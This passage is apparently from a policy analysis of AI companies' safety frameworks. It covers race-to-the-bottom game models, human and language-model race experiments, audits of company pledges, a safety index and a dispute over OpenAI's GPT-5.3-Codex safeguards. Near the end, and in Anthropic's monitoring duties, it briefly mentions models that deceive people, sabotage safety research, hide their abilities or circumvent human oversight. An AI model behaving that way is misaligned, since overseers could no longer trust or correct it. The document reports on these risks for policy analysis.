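A day before the declaration, Anthropic published a system card for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, saying that it did not think the model met the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since the system card concerns a single model and the declaration concerns where the company expects its research to go.

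Letting expectations count is sensible for safety, because faster progress appears in test scores only after the research behind it is finished, and a company that waits for proof will act late. But outsiders can't check an expectation without seeing the forecasts, and Anthropic has not said which future models it has in mind or how much acceleration it expects from them. It is also hard to tell how reluctantly Anthropic made the declaration, since it did so in a document for prospective shareholders, some of whom may well welcome faster research.

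### What the declaration obliges Anthropic to do

Under its own list for this threshold, Anthropic must:

- complete ambitious "moonshot" research projects on security against the world's best-resourced attackers
- reach what it calls an "eyes on everything" state, with logs of all critical AI development work and AI systems that search them for security threats and for suspicious behaviour by staff or by other AI systems
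- assess Claude's behaviour and tendencies systematically, partly by studying the model's inner workings, and try to defeat its own auditing methods
- become better at finding ways past its safeguards than all the participants in its reward programmes for outsiders put together
- publish Risk Reports on the progress and findings of this work, with review by at least one independent outside expert.

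Nothing on this list requires Anthropic to stop training or hold back a model. Anthropic had already launched the security projects by April 2026, and a month before the declaration it said it had completed its Roadmap goal on finding ways past safeguards. The policy sets no deadline for the security, logging and assessment work. It requires Anthropic to delay training or release only in certain situations that depend on what rivals are doing.

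It isn't yet clear how far some of the other duties apply. For instance, Anthropic must obtain a full outside review of any heavily redacted Risk Report that covers a "highly capable" model, defined as one that Anthropic concludes has crossed this threshold. Because the declaration rests on future models, the company could argue that no current model qualifies. In the filing, it said only that it was still "evaluating the implications".

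OpenAI's rule for the same danger takes effect later than Anthropic's but demands more. An OpenAI model reaches the Critical level for self-improvement if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if it lets the company make a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months running. A company whose research had only doubled in speed could fall well short of this level. If a model reached it, OpenAI would have to halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards. Crossing Anthropic's threshold mostly obliges the company to monitor, study and report. Those duties may change how Anthropic trains its next models, but declaring that the threshold has been crossed does not by itself constrain whether it trains them.

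### Vague wording and premature precision

SaferAI, a French nonprofit that studies how companies manage AI risk, graded the frameworks of 12 companies in a study published in December 2025. Its researchers drew up 65 weighted criteria from established practice in safety-critical industries and grouped them under four headings: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governing the whole process. The scores ran from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted all the best practices found across the 12 frameworks would still have scored only 52%.

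SaferAI found that vague wording makes it hard to predict what a company will do. Companies generally didn't state in numbers how much risk they would tolerate or specify which abilities would make them pause development. Larkfield, the invented company, had a numerical rule, so its managers could launch with an 80% misuse filter only by breaking or rewriting the rule, and outsiders could see either. If the rule had required only that the filter "sufficiently minimize" the risk, the managers could have called 80% sufficient and launched on 1 March without breaking it.

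SaferAI scores companies on their documents rather than their conduct, so a careful company that writes little down will do badly. It also weights the scores by its own view of what matters, and its study came out before Anthropic rewrote its framework.

Anthropic replies that precise rules written too early lock in the wrong requirements, and it has examples from its own history. Its first policy, in 2023, required a full round of tests every three months. Anthropic found that this led its teams to put the frequency of tests ahead of their quality, and extended the interval to six months. The policy also required a sixfold safety margin between current models and a dangerous level, but the company's tests could not establish such a margin with any confidence. An early threshold for AI that could copy itself and survive on its own would have triggered stronger protections at a level of ability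 that Anthropic later decided did not need them. It now prefers to require a strong argument that a model is safe, without specifying which tests and controls the argument must rely on.

Anthropic concedes that this approach has a drawback, because developers may have very different ideas of what makes a good argument. It thinks the best solution is for outside bodies to judge the arguments, but few such bodies exist. GovAI has mixed views on the rewrite as a whole. It would rather a company be honest about its constraints than keep commitments it won't follow, but it worries that other companies will use Anthropic's example as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

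The case against specifying tests and technical controls precisely at an early stage is convincing, because they go out of date within months. The case is weaker for the amount of risk a company will accept. Whether a one-in-a-thousand chance of a catastrophe is too high is a choice about values that doesn't require a better test, so a company could make it and publish it now.

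## Why would competition weaken a safety commitment?

A company that publishes how much risk it will accept still has to keep to that limit when a rival is about to launch. Safety work takes time, and the delay is expensive if the first company to market earns much more than the second. Researchers have built simple models of this race to market to find out when careful companies would skimp on safety. Some of these researchers have also had people, and later language models, play one of the races as a game.

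### A race to the bottom that leaves both teams worse off

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between several teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, meaning how good it is at building AI, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the winner is the team with the highest capability minus safety level. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works. At a level of 0.4, there is a 60% chance of a disaster that leaves every team with nothing.

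Enmity, also between 0 and 1, is how much a team minds losing to another. When a team builds a successful AI, its payoff is 1 and every other team's payoff is 1 minus the enmity. Teams with enmity 0 don't care which of them succeeds, while teams with enmity 1 consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that everyone knows everyone's capability, that the leader's is 0.2 higher than the runner-up's, and that enmity is 0.5. If the leader chooses safety level *s*, the runner-up can overtake only by dropping just below *s* − 0.2. Winning that way is worth about *s* − 0.2 to the runner-up, while staying behind is worth 0.5 × *s*. It will therefore overtake whenever

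*s* − 0.2 > 0.5 × *s*, which means whenever *s* > 0.4.

In general, the runner-up overtakes when *s* − lead > (1 − enmity) × *s*, or *s* > lead ÷ enmity. The leader wants to win as safely as it can, so it sets *s* to its lead divided by enmity, or to 1 if the division gives more than 1. This matches the paper's result. In the example, a runner-up facing a leader at 0.4 would have to drop to 0.2 to win, and winning would be worth 0.2, the same as staying behind.

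The teams could reach this point in small steps. If both start at full safety, the runner-up can take the lead by lowering its safety level to 0.79. The leader gets back in front by dropping to 0.98, the runner-up drops to 0.77, and so on until the leader is at 0.4 and the runner-up at 0.2. The outcome is then worth 0.4 to the leader and 0.2 to the runner-up, compared with 1 and 0.5 if both had stayed at full safety. This can happen without either team being reckless by nature, because each step makes sense to the team that takes it.

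### If the leader keeps its promise anyway

Armstrong and colleagues don't consider binding promises, but one is easy to add to their model. If the leader publicly commits to a safety level of 0.9 and sticks to it, the runner-up wins with a level just under 0.7, because it doesn't have to go any lower. The risk of disaster falls from 60% to about 30%. The leader loses the race, but the outcome is worth only slightly less to it, 0.35 instead of 0.4.

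If a third team has a capability only 0.05 below the runner-up's, those two teams race each other once the leader is out of contention. A lead of 0.05 divided by enmity of 0.5 gives a safety level of 0.1, which means a 90% risk of disaster. In this case, keeping the same promise makes everyone less safe.

One company's promise can help or harm, depending on how close the companies trailing it are to one another. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports an Anthropic executive's remark that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" if "competitors are blazing ahead". The remark would be wrong in the first race and right in the second.

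### More rivals, more information and less enmity

Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random between zero and some maximum. The higher the maximum, the more skill matters compared with cutting corners. With a maximum of 2 and enmity of 1, their formulas give these risks of disaster:

| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even their own | 0% | 60% |
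| Only their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

More teams usually mean more danger, because the top two are likely to be closer in capability. But adding teams can lower the danger when capability matters a lot and each team knows only its own. Only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one. With a maximum capability of 6 and enmity of 0.5, the risk is about 2.1% with two teams and 0.5% with five.

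In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, teams are safest when they know nothing about each other's progress or their own, because a team that can't tell how close the race is has less reason to take a big risk. Companies' safety commitments often include a promise to publish what a new AI system can do, which could undermine safety by showing rivals how far behind they are. But rivals can also learn from these reports what safeguards a company has in place, and Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can make it harder to build trust. The teams in their model never have to wonder whether a rival is keeping its word, so the model leaves out the main benefit of openness.

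Companies can reduce their enmity. Armstrong and colleagues suggest sharing discoveries, merging projects or agreeing on common aims. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds to the model a pledge that the winner will give part of any enormous profits to good causes. Suppose that, in the race with a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, both teams pledge half the prize and value a donated dollar at 60 cents. Success is now worth 0.8 to the winner and 0.55 to the loser. Relative to winning, losing is only as bad as it would be if enmity were about 0.31, so the leader's safety level rises from 0.4 to 0.64. Both teams are better off despite the donation because disaster is much less likely.

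The pledge works only if everyone joins and expects the winner to pay. Bova and colleagues accept that this expectation is hard to establish, because a company that had just made an immense fortune from powerful AI might be able to obstruct the courts.

### When companies copy whatever pays

The teams in these models calculate their best move exactly. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) instead uses methods from evolutionary biology to model companies that imitate whichever competitors are doing better. Companies meet in pairs and race to complete a number of development steps. Each company either plays Safe, paying for precautions, or plays Unsafe, which is faster but risks a setback that wipes out its winnings.

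The table shows roughly what a company can expect to gain in a short race for a huge prize, where Unsafe companies move 1.5 times as fast and face a 60% risk of a setback. The values are shares of the prize and include credit for finishing sooner.

| | Rival plays Safe | Rival plays Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Company plays Safe | 0.5 | 0 |
| Company plays Unsafe | 0.6 | 0.3 |

If the prize is worth 1, two Safe companies get 0.5 each. An Unsafe company competing against a Safe one wins the whole prize 1.5 times as fast but keeps it only 40% of the time, so its expected payoff is 1.5 × 0.4 = 0.6, and the Safe company gets nothing. Two Unsafe companies split that payoff and get 0.3 each. Each company therefore does better by playing Unsafe whatever its rival does, even though both would do better if both played Safe. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, in which sensible individual choices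 lead to a bad joint result.

The dilemma arises only at intermediate levels of risk. Companies as a group do better playing Safe when the risk is above 1 − 1/speed, which is 33% at a speed of 1.5. But Safe play spreads by imitation only when the risk is above 1 − 1/(3 × speed), which is 78% at the same speed. Between 33% and 78%, companies drift into Unsafe play that leaves them all worse off. Above 78%, fear of a setback keeps them Safe even without a commitment. Below 33%, they gain from taking the risk, and the researchers argue that regulation would only hold back useful innovation.

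In that last conclusion, "better" means better for the racing companies. Han and colleagues found the same three zones when they spread the damage among the racers, but their model leaves out harm to anyone outside the race. If a failure could also kill members of the public, a 30% risk would be far too high, and companies and the public would disagree over a much wider range of risks.

The length of the race also matters. If the prize is so distant that steady earnings along the way are worth more, Safe play takes over even at a 60% risk, as does starting Safe and then copying the rival's last move. A belief that the decisive breakthrough is a year or two away could therefore weaken commitments, even if that belief is mistaken.

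### Pledges with and without sanctions

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models a race in which two companies can pledge beforehand to play Safe. The agreement takes effect only if both accept it. A company can also refuse openly, play Safe without pledging, or pledge and then cheat. Some of the companies that keep their word punish cheats by slowing them down, which also slows the punisher.

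The results depend on how well punishment works. In an efficient version, the punisher gives up 0.3 of its speed and the cheat's speed falls by 1, from 1.5 to 0.5. Companies that pledge, keep the pledge and punish cheats then become the most common type in the lower part of the dilemma zone. If punishment slows the punisher as much as the cheat, some cheats survive, but there is still less Unsafe play across much of the dilemma zone than with the same punishment and no pledges. Punishment by an outside institution has much the same effect.

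Pledges also have an advantage over punishing everyone who plays Unsafe, because they don't suppress risk-taking where the companies gain from it. A company can openly decline to pledge and take risks, and companies that have pledged protect themselves by playing Unsafe against it.

Without a penalty, the payoffs are again those in the table. A cheat that has pledged gets 0.6 against a rival that keeps its word, and the rival gets nothing. A bare pledge doesn't stop this, and may even make trusting victims easier to find. The White House commitments, which nobody was assigned to check, look much like a bare pledge. Real companies also can't directly slow a rival's research. Han and colleagues suggest damage to a cheat's public reputation, or legal contracts, as substitutes. But punishers in the model can see when a rival has played Unsafe, while a real company may not know whether a competitor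 skipped a test or passed a model that should have failed.

### Five conditions for cooperation

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, ask in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) when a company should be careful in the hope that others will be too. Companies cooperate, in their sense, if each keeps up an acceptable level of safety work, and they can still compete for research and customers as hard as before.

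Let *p* be the chance, in a company's own estimate, that its rival will be careful. Careful development is the better choice if

*p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b* > *p* × *c* + (1 − *p*) × *d*,

where *a* is what the company gets if both are careful, *b* if only it is careful, *c* if only the rival is, and *d* if neither is. Askell and colleagues derive five conditions that make cooperation more likely:

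- **High trust:** the company thinks its rival will probably be careful (*p* is high).
- **Shared upside:** both gain a lot if both are careful (*a* is high).
- **Low exposure:** a company that is careful alone doesn't lose much (*b* is not too low).
- **Low advantage:** a company that cuts corners alone doesn't gain much (*c* is low).
- **Shared downside:** both suffer if neither is careful (*d* is low).

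In the race with a 60% risk, *a* is 0.5, *b* is 0, *c* is 0.6 and *d* is 0.3. Trust alone isn't enough to make companies careful in that race, because even a company certain that its rival will be careful does better by being Unsafe (0.6 against 0.5). If courts made Unsafe companies pay damages worth a fifth of their expected winnings, *c* would fall to 0.48 and *d* to 0.24. Being careful would then be the better choice, but only for a company more than 92% sure that its rival will be careful too. If damages took half, 43% would be enough. A modest penalty can therefore leave cooperation possible but fragile, while a larger one makes it much easier to sustain.

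A company that sees a rival trusting it less has reason to trust that rival less in return, so one broken promise can lead to further loss of trust on both sides. Repeated dealings make cooperation easier, because a company that cuts corners today has to face the same rivals next year. Askell and colleagues expect cooperation to be hardest when the leading companies are close together, which agrees with the race-to-the-precipice model.

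### Can one company start a race to the top?

Competition might also raise safety standards. According to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic hoped its original policy would encourage other companies to introduce similar ones, in a "race to the top". A company that is both safe and commercially successful might attract customers and researchers who care about safety, and show regulators that strict standards are commercially viable. Its rivals would then copy it to avoid falling behind. In Askell and colleagues' terms, a company would be at less of a disadvantage if it alone were careful, and would gain less if it alone cut corners.

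According to GovAI, Anthropic published the first safety framework of this kind in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones. Market pressure may not be the main reason, since 16 companies promised two governments at the Seoul summit that they would publish a framework. Anthropic's example could still have helped by giving those governments something specific to ask for. Publishing a framework is much easier than holding back a model, so the spread of frameworks is only weak evidence that companies have also adopted the harder parts.

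Companies can copy a retreat just as easily, which is why GovAI worries about the example set by Anthropic's 2026 rewrite.

Customers are more likely to reward safety when they would suffer from a failure themselves. A bank has good reason to pay more for a model that doesn't leak its clients' data or invent figures. It has much less reason to pay for a filter that stops a stranger from getting help with a biological weapon, because the bank is no more exposed to that danger than anyone else. A race to the top is therefore plausible for reliability and privacy, but less so for the catastrophic risks that safety frameworks mainly address, unless customers fear for their reputation or governments buy only from careful firms. If safety does sell, a company would probably provide it even without a commitment.

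### What happened when people played the race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) turned the evolutionary model into an online game with real money. They recruited 471 people, of whom 340 finished, and their main regressions cover 338. Each participant ran an imaginary company in a race against one other person. In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them one step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps. Unsafe also paid more in each round, whatever the other player did. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and after every later round. The player ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

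Only a player who won or tied the race could suffer a setback, which wiped out everything they had earned in it. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by the group's maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. A winner in the 60% group who had chosen Unsafe in six of nine rounds therefore faced a 40% risk.

In a typical nine-round race, two players who always chose Safe could expect 59 units each. Two who always chose Unsafe could expect 61 units each at a maximum risk of 10%, but only 27 at 60% and 7 at 90%. In the two riskier groups, both players could therefore expect much less if they always chose Unsafe than if they always chose Safe.

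The data did not support the hypotheses the researchers had registered in advance. They expected less Unsafe play at 90% than at 60%, but the average rate was 56.4% at 90% and 55.8% at 60%. They also expected a person's taste for risk, measured by a choice between gambles before the race, to predict Unsafe play, but it did not.

The 10% group had a higher rate, at 64.0%. (One figure caption in the paper has the direction backwards.) The difference from the other two groups was statistically significant in a simple comparison but not in the regressions, which covered round two onwards and adjusted for participants' backgrounds. The researchers added the 10% group later, and 69% of its participants came from South Africa, compared with 23% of the 60% group, so risk may not explain the whole difference.

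The clearest other pattern was that people tended to choose Unsafe after their rival had done so. In one of the simpler regressions, the coefficient on the rival's last move is 0.863, which gives an odds ratio of about 2.37 (*e* raised to the power 0.863). Someone who would choose Unsafe half the time after a rival's Safe move would choose it about 70% of the time after an Unsafe one. In the fullest regression, the coefficient is 0.607 and the odds ratio about 1.83, so that person would choose Unsafe about 65% of the time after a rival's Unsafe move.

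A third regression, of the type the researchers preregistered, accounts for some pairs being more inclined to play Unsafe throughout. The odds ratio is then only about 1.33 and falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Part of the apparent reaction to a rival's last move may therefore reflect differences between pairs.

The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. In the fullest regression, each step of lead was associated with about 26% lower odds of choosing Unsafe, but only when both players had just chosen Safe, and the result was barely significant. When a player had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, being further ahead was associated with slightly more Unsafe play. Unsafe moves also put players ahead, so cause and effect are hard to separate. Fernández Domingos and Han describe these analyses as exploratory and warn against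 reading them as causal.

The experiment also had no group without competition. Every participant had a rival and could win the same prize, and only the maximum risk varied. It can show how people behave in a race, but not how much more safely they would have acted without one.

### What happened when language models played it

Both researchers also worked on a follow-up, *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026), which tested seven language models on the same game. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time. The models ranged from 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83% for Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 at 22% and Claude Opus 5 at 33%.

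The evolutionary theory also fits their results for people badly. At its main setting, the theory predicts Unsafe play 99% of the time when the maximum risk is 10%, 98% when it is 60% and 2% when it is 90%, but people barely changed their behaviour between 60% and 90%. Claude Opus 5 came closer to the theory than people did at the two extremes, choosing Unsafe almost every time at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest.

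People's play also varied far more than GPT-5-nano's. When the researchers sorted the games into 11 common patterns of play, people's games fell into all 11, while 95% of GPT-5-nano's fell into three.

The models' choices depended heavily on how their instructions described the company executive's appetite for risk. The researchers tested six levels, and moving from the most cautious description to the boldest raised the rate of Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. But people's measured appetite for risk barely predicted their choices.

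A model can also make plausible moves without following what is happening in the game. Pham and colleagues tested this with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that was not among the seven players. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but correctly worked out the state of the race after a move only 22% of the time and the expected payoff 17% of the time.

In races with three, four and five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano's rate didn't rise steadily with group size either. This is weak evidence against the prediction that more rivals make a race more dangerous, because adding players also changed the payoffs and lengthened the instructions. These models also aren't reliable substitutes for an executive deciding whether to delay a product.

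### What the models and games leave out

In the experiment, a player who took every risk and lost the race kept all the money earned along the way. A real company can cause an accident and be sued for it whether or not it is winning, which should make companies more careful than the players were. But unlike the players, companies can also harm outsiders, and they have less reason to be careful when most of the harm would fall on strangers.

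The models also tend to overstate how much a company loses by not being first. Larkfield, the invented company whose rule delayed its launch by six weeks, lost $60 million in sales but not its whole market. Askell and colleagues point out that being first isn't always an advantage, because later companies can learn from the leader's research and customers. AI development may also be a continuing contest to stay ahead, with no finish line. Their assumption that companies care only about profit is meant to explore a pessimistic case, not to describe real companies. Employees and managers often care what their products do to people, and Askell and colleagues warn that treating companies as if nobody there cared can help make it true.

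Customers, courts and regulators already discourage corner-cutting in other businesses. Drug companies gain a great deal from being first, but Askell and colleagues think the most plausible reason these companies don't race to the bottom on safety is that unsafe products cost them so much. They expect the same pressures to be weaker in AI. Buyers can't easily judge how safe a complex model is, and waiting for accidents to find out is dangerous if the first one could be catastrophic. Failures also damage a company's reputation only if people notice them and can trace them to the company.

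Liability gives a company little extra reason to prevent damage beyond what it could pay for. A firm worth $10 billion would lose the same $10 billion whether it caused $10 billion of damage or $500 billion. A regulator can act before the harm occurs and require the same precautions of every competitor, so a careful company no longer has to fear losing to a careless one. But the regulator has to understand the technology well enough to recognise an unsafe model, and a company that dislikes the rules may be able to move to another country.

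## Do companies do what they promised?

If the race models are right, companies under pressure will break promises that nobody checks. Nobody was assigned to check whether companies kept the 2023 White House pledge, so the researchers who later audited it had to rely on what the signatories chose to publish. They found public evidence for only about half of what the companies had promised. Watchdog groups have also accused OpenAI, Google and xAI of releasing particular models in breach of their own safety frameworks. These accusations compare a written rule with an actual launch, so they are better evidence of how a company behaves when a rule gets in its way than an audit is.

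### How to score a vague promise

Wang and colleagues divided the eight White House commitments into 30 indicators, each taken word for word from the pledge. For each of the 16 signatories, they asked whether its public documents showed that it had done what each indicator describes, which makes 480 yes-or-no judgements. They used only material the companies had published by 31 December 2024, not leaks or press reports.

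One indicator comes from a promise to "empower" trust and safety teams, the staff who deal with harmful uses of a company's products. The pledge doesn't define "empower", so the researchers set their own criteria. To earn the point, a company had to name such a team and show that it gave the team adequate resources, authority to address risks, or both. Two researchers scored every company separately and recorded a source and a quotation for each score. When they disagreed, all four authors discussed the case.

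Amazon described training its employees in fairness and privacy, and Adobe described an AI ethics engineering team. Neither showed that a trust and safety team had any power, so both got zero. Only Google and Inflection earned the point, because both had made trust and safety checks part of their launch preparations and had authorised their teams to block malicious users.

Microsoft and IBM also scored zero, although their ethics chiefs had told Reuters in 2021 about panels that restricted products and turned away customers. Those panels may not count as trust and safety teams, and the researchers looked for actions since the start of 2023. Even so, a company with real internal controls can score zero on this method if it doesn't write about them.

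The two scorers initially agreed on 363 of the 480 judgements, or 75.6%. Wang and colleagues call this substantial agreement, but two people awarding points at random, at the same average rate, would agree about half the time. The researchers attribute much of the disagreement to the pledge's ambiguous wording. Each indicator is worth 3.3 percentage points, so small differences between companies mean little. OpenAI's lead over Anthropic, 83.3% to 80%, is a difference of one indicator.

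### Which promises companies could document

The average score was about 53%, though it ranges from 52% to 54% across versions of the paper. OpenAI came first, followed by Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. Apple came last with four points out of 30 (13.3%), but it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0%, and the eight that signed that September averaged 44.6%. The two-month head start probably explains little of the gap, because both groups had more than 15 months to publish something. Inflection signed in July but scored only 36.7%.

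Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety work, took the top six places and averaged 74.4%, compared with 40.7% for everyone else. Some of this gap comes from the scoring method, which counted Forum membership as evidence for two indicators on sharing information. Those indicators are worth 6.7 points, about a fifth of the gap.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights from theft, averaging 17%, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. Wang and colleagues also give a figure of 22.9%. The difference is entirely due to Palantir, which they give zero in one place and full marks in another. Companies have good reason not to publish details of their security, and some signatories have few weights to protect because they largely don't develop models. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each earned two of the three points, which suggests that other companies could disclose more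 without helping thieves.

The best result, 92.2% for marking AI-generated sound and images, is inflated because the researchers gave full marks to the many companies that made no such material. Anthropic received four points this way. Without those four indicators, it would have scored 20 out of 26, or 77%. For a company near the bottom with 11 points, four such points would be more than a third of its total.

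All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which also serves as advertising. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing non-public information with government, through agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models. Eight companies scored zero on rewarding outsiders who report weaknesses. This is harder to excuse than silence about security, because a reward scheme works better when people know about it.

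A zero usually means only that the researchers found no evidence, since most of the commitments didn't oblige companies to publish anything. The exception is the commitment to report publicly, which a company breaks by publishing nothing. Only five companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) earned the point for publishing the results of safety tests. This is the audit's best evidence of broken promises, but it isn't conclusive, because the pledge covered only new models above a certain level of capability, and some of the other 11 companies may not have released one.

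A point doesn't prove good conduct either, because the researchers gave credit for constructive steps even when a company was also doing something that undercut them. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it works with two child protection organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

The researchers judged some companies more strictly than the companies judged themselves. Meta claimed to have met the commitment on sharing information by publishing material about its models, but the researchers wanted sharing beyond what was already public. Salesforce claimed credit for a scheme that pays people to find security flaws, but did not say that the scheme covered its AI systems.

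In Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, several people defend the pledge as a good first step because it was faster and more flexible than legislation and let policymakers see prototypes of possible rules. The audit partly supports this view, since it identifies which promises are too vague to check and would need rewriting before becoming law.

### The AI Safety Index

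The audit's evidence ends in 2024, several generations of models ago. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers the period up to 3 June 2026. Seven reviewers, most of them academics, graded nine companies in six areas, using evidence on 37 indicators. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected the evidence from public sources and a survey that five companies answered. Each reviewer graded only areas within their expertise and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute then averaged the grades on the American scale, from 4 for an A to 0 for an F.

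| Company | Winter 2025 grade | Summer 2026 grade | Summer 2026 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | D | D- | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | 0.87 |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | not graded | F | 0.33 |

Four of the eight companies with an earlier grade got a worse one, and only Meta improved. Some of the changes are tiny. OpenAI missed a C+ by 0.02 points, and the Future of Life Institute itself gives it a C+ in one place in the text. The institute had also added two indicators since the winter, on safety incidents and military use, and one new reviewer had joined the panel, so a lower grade doesn't necessarily mean a company behaved worse. In early December 2026, the institute's website still listed the summer edition as the latest.

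The index mostly measures companies against the reviewers' standards rather than the companies' own promises, so a company could get an F without breaking any promise. But some of the evidence does concern promises. Mistral and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) agreed at the Seoul summit to publish a safety framework by early 2025, and neither had one by June 2026. The reviewers also found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba had treated whistleblowers in ways that were inconsistent with their own policies. Meta, for example, had a reasonable written policy but was enforcing an agreement that barred someone from criticising the company.

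### Is disclosure the same as conduct?

The main objection to the index is that it rewards companies for what they disclose. The institute largely accepts this, acknowledging that it can't easily tell a company with poor practices from one that publishes little, and that it has to assume official reports are truthful. It didn't try to grade how much companies spend on protecting model weights, because they rarely disclose it. The index therefore can't show whether companies have improved at protecting model weights, the area where they did worst in the White House audit.

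The objection applies less to the "current harms" area, which includes standard safety test results for each company's main model and a record of serious incidents. xAI got an F there, partly because of reports that people had used its Grok model to make sexual images of minors. Whitehead (2026), in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, describes a separate project that compares how leading models behave as autonomous agents. It found large differences between models, and open-weight models did worst. Such tests can reveal that a model is unsafe regardless of what its developer publishes, but not whether the developer followed its own procedures.

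The institute also campaigns, which affects the grades it gives. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that it has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic risks from AI, and that several reviewers share its concerns. The grade for sharing information depends partly on whether a company answered the institute's survey and whether it endorsed a 2025 call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it would be safe and controllable. A company can therefore lose marks for disagreeing with the institute.

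A company that thinks extreme risks are exaggerated will do badly in the "existential safety" area. According to the reviewers, Mistral's leaders consistently downplay such risks. But Mistral also got an F in four of the other five areas, so its view of extreme risks alone doesn't explain its overall grade.

Mistral told Axios that the index penalises open-source developers. Its customers can download its models and add whatever safety controls they need, and outsiders can examine the models. This is a reasonable argument against expecting Mistral to run the same filters as a company that keeps its weights private, but it doesn't explain why Mistral hasn't published the framework it promised.

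Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that the survey was already influencing discussions inside companies and that more than half of them had answered it. Tegmark has an interest in the index's success, and answering a survey is a small step. But if companies care about their grades, the index could put some pressure on them even though it cannot enforce anything.

### Did OpenAI skip a safeguard for GPT-5.3-Codex?

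OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, on 5 February 2026. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), it was the first model the company treated as High in cybersecurity. It passed the thresholds on all three of OpenAI's tests: professional-level hacking puzzles, attacks on real web applications, and a multi-step attack on a simulated network. Every earlier model had fallen short on at least one. On the web application test, GPT-5.3-Codex scored only slightly higher than its predecessor, 90% compared with 87%.

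OpenAI wrote that it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the High level, but it applied the rating as a precaution because it could not rule that out.

The dispute is about which safeguards the High rating required. The framework separates safeguards against misuse, in which people use a model to do harm, from safeguards against misalignment, in which a model acts against its developer's wishes. The misalignment standard, as quoted in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, is to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of "a misaligned model circumventing human control and oversight" and causing severe harm.

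OpenAI did add safeguards against misuse. *Cyber Safety*, its guide for developers, says the company trained the model to refuse clearly malicious requests. Automated monitors look for suspicious activity and send high-risk traffic to GPT-5.2, a model less capable of cyberattacks. The company's launch announcement, quoted in Fortune (2026), also mentioned special access for trusted users and called the whole package OpenAI's "most comprehensive cybersecurity safety stack to date".

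The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, said OpenAI had apparently left out the misalignment safeguards. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) describes these as protections against a model that deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides its true abilities. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, so the group accused OpenAI of breaking the law as well as its own rule.

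OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, though it conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". It had explained in the system card that it reads the framework as requiring the extra safeguards only if a model combines High cybersecurity ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. OpenAI said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy in indirect tests, and that its internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, agreed. It also said it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. OpenAI was confident that it had complied with the law. California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

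Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the campaign group Encode, answered that the wording "doesn't look ambiguous to me". Encode's founder, Sneha Revanur, is one of the seven reviewers for the AI Safety Index. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article that sets out the Midas Project's case, Gallagher reports that Zvi Mowshowitz and the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler also found the rule clear. Gallagher adds that OpenAI acknowledged on page 29 of the card that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

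OpenAI's claim that the rule is ambiguous has some independent support. In April 2025, ten months before the dispute, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* took the rule to mean that a High rating in cybersecurity triggers misalignment safeguards for large-scale use inside the company, but qualified this with "probably". So at least one outside reader was already unsure about the rule. But that reading makes the safeguards depend on how widely staff use the model, not on how long it can work alone, so it gives little support to the interpretation OpenAI later adopted.

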